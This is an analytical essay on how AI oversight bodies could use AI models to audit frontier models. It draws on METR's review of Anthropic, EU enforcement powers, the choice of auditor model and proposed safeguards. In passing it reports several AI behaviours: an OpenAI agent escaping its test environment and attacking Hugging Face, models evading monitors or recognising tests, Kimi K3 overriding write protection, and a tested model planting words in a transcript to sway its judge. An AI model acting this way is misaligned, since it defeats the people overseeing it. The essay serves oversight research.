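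The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to access a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), and the servers it runs on, and to get any level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

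A company does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, and the Act sets aside no time for testing beforehand. The Commission can urgently block a release if it sees signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage, but it calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice". In the months before its powers began, the office had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

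The EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in the summer. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030 and adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to help.

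The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. It has more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders previously led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their experience is hard to find elsewhere, but it also gives the institute personal ties to companies it tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers. Lawfare's article on the administration's de facto licensing system describes a June 2026 executive order that calls for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models that same month, so a developer may not feel free to refuse access.

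UK AISI has the clearest public record of using AI in this work. It runs Petri in its sabotage tests, and in autumn 2026 it released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. The EU's rules on evaluations set no conditions for AI tools, so they do not restrict the choice of auditor model.

### Reading the developer's case and testing its model

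An official reading a developer's safety report does much the same job as a drug reviewer reading a trial report, and an AI review tool could fail in the same ways. Testing the developer's model produces evidence that the developer did not select, but testing has its own weaknesses, such as models that can detect when they are being tested.

METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report shows why an oversight body needs to check a developer's argument and also have evidence from outside the submission. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that the argument relied on a small staff survey and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other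 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Reading showed that the argument was weak, but testing supported its conclusion. A language model might have caught the miscount if given the individual survey answers, but it could not have supplied the missing tests.

Tests can also mislead if an oversight body spends too little on them. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small agency could run the right test with too little computing power and get a falsely reassuring result.

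### What METR learned at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn without legal powers, and how much the developer still controls. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The data covered training methods, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

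METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On a composite of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

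The access mattered because Anthropic's public account was less complete. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report included a central estimate just below two and the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

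METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even an excellent review tool could not have found the private estimate in the public report.

Readers cannot check METR's own conclusions in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered.

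Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence was that it could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, since many readers worry about faster development. But without the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment on the main question.

The assessment also had gaps unrelated to publication. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it reviewed records and interviews without testing the models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

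METR has worked under different terms during 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies, while Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's work | What it could examine | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and internal information | Leave without public notice; redact its own non-public information |
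| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | The internal risk report | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Internal data and interviews | Decline requests; redact non-public information |

METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it depends on AI companies for access. In the four-company pilot, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it contested few redactions. METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices, but a less candid evaluator could make the same choices without disclosing them.

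Officials at the AI Office, who can restrict a model, would see the evidence without needing the developer's permission. The public might still see little more than METR's readers did, because EU law also protects business secrets.

Anthropic also gave METR free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR spent mostly on analysing data. In a separate note in July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. Kwa disclosed this, and also that some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Both cases show how easily a developer's model can help assess its developer, though neither suggests that Claude skewed a result.

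### Four choices of auditor model

An oversight body could use the audited developer's own model, a rival's, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), or one that a government has built or hosts, though each option involves trade-offs.

| | Developer's own | Rival's | Open-weight | Government-built or hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Possibly the highest | High | Often somewhat lower | High if hosted from a top developer, otherwise low |
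| Conflict of interest | Direct | The rival gains from a bad result | Depends on who trained it | Remains if a developer trained it |
| Correlated error | Probably the worst | Substantial | Substantial | Same as the model it copies |
| Confidentiality | Developer may see the auditor's questions | Rival may see the developer's secrets | Good on the body's own servers | Good |
| Continuity of supply | Weak | Weak | Strong | Fairly strong |

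If an oversight body used a developer's own model to review that developer's submission, a developer that could read the prompts would learn what the body suspects, although its secrets would not be exposed to anyone new. The EU's power to have logging switched off appears to cover access to the model under evaluation, so the EU's AI Office would probably need a contract banning logging if it used another of the developer's models for its review.

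An oversight body could also lose access to a model when it most needs it. If the AI Office ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model, and the office was using that model for its audits, the order would also remove the model it relied on to audit.

A rival has no reason to protect the developer under review, but it does have a reason to welcome bad news about that developer. Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment to keep it from other developers, and an auditor who pasted that evidence into a rival's online service would be giving it to one of those developers. Hossain and colleagues also found that using models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors.

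An oversight body can avoid most of these difficulties by running an open-weight model on its own servers, because nobody else sees the prompts or can take the copy away. Such models can also perform well. In July 2026, developers ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

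Running Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. A government would also want to know whether a foreign developer had trained the model to favour the developer's country, and AuditBench showed how hard a slight political preference can be to find. In Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3 sometimes overrode write protection, which is a concern in an agent that handles evidence.

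A government would have the clearest ownership of a model it built itself, but Europe has no leading model, and the AI Office's evaluation unit has too few people to train one. Hosting a developer's model is more realistic, and the Pentagon's version of Claude showed that the developer can give up control of it. But the model would keep any blind spots or loyalties from its training, and higher authorities could still order the oversight body to stop using it.

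### When the strongest auditor belongs to the company under audit

Developers have their best models before anyone else does. Anthropic's staff use some models that the company never releases, and METR needed those models' scores to see how fast progress had become. When a new model is far ahead of its competitors, the only auditor that can fully follow its work may be that model or a closely related one.

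Delays in updating models also matter more than they used to. METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it previously made in two. If a security review or purchasing process leaves an agency with a year-old auditing model, the agency is therefore about twice as far behind as the same delay would once have left it. The Idaho laboratory's GPT-4o, for example, was already 21 months old.

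An older model can miss things. For example, it may accept a plausible explanation of a computer program when it cannot work out what the program does, or write test scenarios that a newer target easily recognises as artificial. METR (2026) described an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. AISI similarly found that newer models more often evade a monitor that cannot see their reasoning.

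A weaker auditor still has advantages. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and the auditor can question the target hundreds of times, take its time reading a finished transcript and compare an answer with what the computer actually did. Even AuditBench's small investigator succeeded in most runs with its best tool. An older model is therefore worth using, but its failure to find problems deserves less weight as the capability gap between it and the target grows.

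The same distinction helps when the auditor has a conflict of interest, as when a developer's model reviews another of that developer's models. If the review flags cheating, a person can check the transcript, but a review that flags nothing gives them no specific finding to check. An oversight body could reasonably use the developer's model to look for problems without treating a lack of findings as evidence that there are none.

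A second model from another developer would help, though less than if the two models' errors were independent. Suppose the strongest auditor finds 60 of 100 flaws and an open-weight model finds 40 (invented figures). With independent errors, the two together would find 76. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on a different task, they would find about 67. A second set of runs would therefore still catch about seven flaws that the strongest auditor missed.

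### Does the argument from other regulators hold?

The case for worrying about AI oversight bodies borrows from drugs, reactors and securities filings. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An agency has too few experts to check everything it should.
2. The company under review produces most of the evidence.
3. The agency therefore adopts AI tools, and its staff come to rely on them.
4. Staff miss some of what the tools miss, and companies learn where the tools are weak.
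5. The agency can then clear a product that nobody has properly examined.

The shortage of experts is at least as severe in AI as elsewhere. The AI Office's 36 evaluators cover several large developers and risks ranging from biological weapons to mass manipulation. By contrast, the NRC can divide a single power uprate review among many specialist branches.

Developers also produce much of the evidence and can know things that officials don't. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the European Parliament's lead member on AI complained that politicians had learned of it from a corporate blog.

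The FDA depends on the sponsor's trial because repeating it would take years and thousands of patients. But with enough access, an AI oversight body such as AISI can copy a model and put it through the same situation a thousand times in an afternoon. This considerably weakens the second step of the argument if the body gets the model and not just the report.

It is less certain whether staff would come to rely on the tools. Nobody has published an experiment on automation bias among AI evaluators. Evaluators know how language models fail, which may make them more careful than a toxicologist would be. But expertise only partly protected the radiologists, and evaluators who use these models all day could easily grow comfortable with them.

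Developers can learn where the tools are weak, since the auditing tool Petri is public and the models it uses as auditors may be their own. Even a developer with no wish to cheat might run Petri during training and fix whatever it finds. The remaining flaws will then be mainly ones that Petri misses, and an oversight body that runs Petri afterwards will get a clean result.

The last step needs rewording for AI oversight bodies, because they mostly do not approve anything. In the EU, a misleading clean result would lead the oversight body not to request documents or not to start an evaluation. This failure would be harder to notice than a bad drug approval, which leaves a signed decision.

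Two further differences make AI oversight harder than the comparison with drug regulation suggests. First, unlike a drug, a model can help write its own safety report and, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, debug the software that tests it. If the oversight body then used a closely related model to review the report, that model might accept the report's argument because it would have produced the same one. Second, a model being tested could put words in a transcript that influence the model judging it, which would be a hidden instruction from the product itself.

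AI oversight also has almost no record of past decisions. The FDA can test Elsa on old applications in which reviewers found serious problems, and the SEC can train a classifier on known misconduct, but the AI Office has had its formal powers for only four months. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about safety and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. One advantage is that a review tool with no precedents cannot steer evaluators towards whatever past approvals had in common.

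### Speed against scrutiny

The best argument for using frontier models in oversight is that people cannot read enough. A person who spent ten minutes reading each of AuditBench's 11,648 investigations would need about 1,940 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A developer could release several models in that time. A body that refused to use AI would have to examine a tiny sample of each model's behaviour or finish its work after the model was in wide use.

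AI review has also produced useful results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Besides using the AI review, METR had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether anything had made the test results misleading.

The opposing worry is that a large number of clean transcripts will look like thorough scrutiny. An agency could truthfully announce that it had run 10,000 audits even if its auditor could not detect the flaw in any of them. More runs make it less likely that a flaw is missed by chance, but they don't help if every run has the same blind spot. Officials under pressure from a company and a minister to finish quickly would be very tempted to rely on the number of audits.

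Each argument is right about a different task. AI saves the most time in searching for problems, where a false alarm wastes some staff time. The danger is greatest when officials treat a clean search as a reason to stop looking. A sensible division of work would let AI search as widely as the budget allows, but leave any conclusion that a serious risk is absent to named people who give their reasons in writing.

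### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A legal right to access is the most basic safeguard. METR's experience is good evidence that one is needed, since the developer could decline requests and a planned check never took place. There is little evidence yet on how well the EU's version works. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would give the evidence to people with public authority without disclosing it to competitors.

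Conflict-of-interest rules should cover the models used in audits as well as the people. Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission has to consider any shared ownership, staff or resources and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who could not finish an audit without the company's model would arguably be operationally dependent. Requiring experts to declare which models they use and who pays for them would take almost no effort. Nobody has tested whether such declarations improve audits, but they would help readers decide how far to trust an audit that finds no problems.

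There is better evidence for testing an auditor with planted flaws. Before an audit, an oversight body could train a known flaw into a copy of the target model, or have the developer do it, and see whether its auditor finds the flaw. AuditBench shows that this is practical. But the result depends heavily on how the flaw was trained in, so the test is more useful for exposing a bad auditor than for proving that an auditor is good.

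Outside experts can also test an oversight system by attacking it directly. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported in October. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. The exercise produced a lot of useful information for six weeks of combined labour, and an oversight body could invite the same kind of attack on its own auditor.

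People should read a random sample of the transcripts that the auditor passed. If they read 300 and find no serious problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed transcripts contain one. This works only if the readers can recognise a serious problem, and it is unlikely to catch a flaw that appears once in 100,000 conversations. It is still the easiest way to discover that an auditor is routinely missing something obvious.

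An oversight body also has to protect what it learns, or developers will have a good reason to withhold information. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. The EU requires its outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the same requirement should apply to the auditor model, because after a few audits its logs would contain several companies' secrets and a list of each model's known weaknesses.
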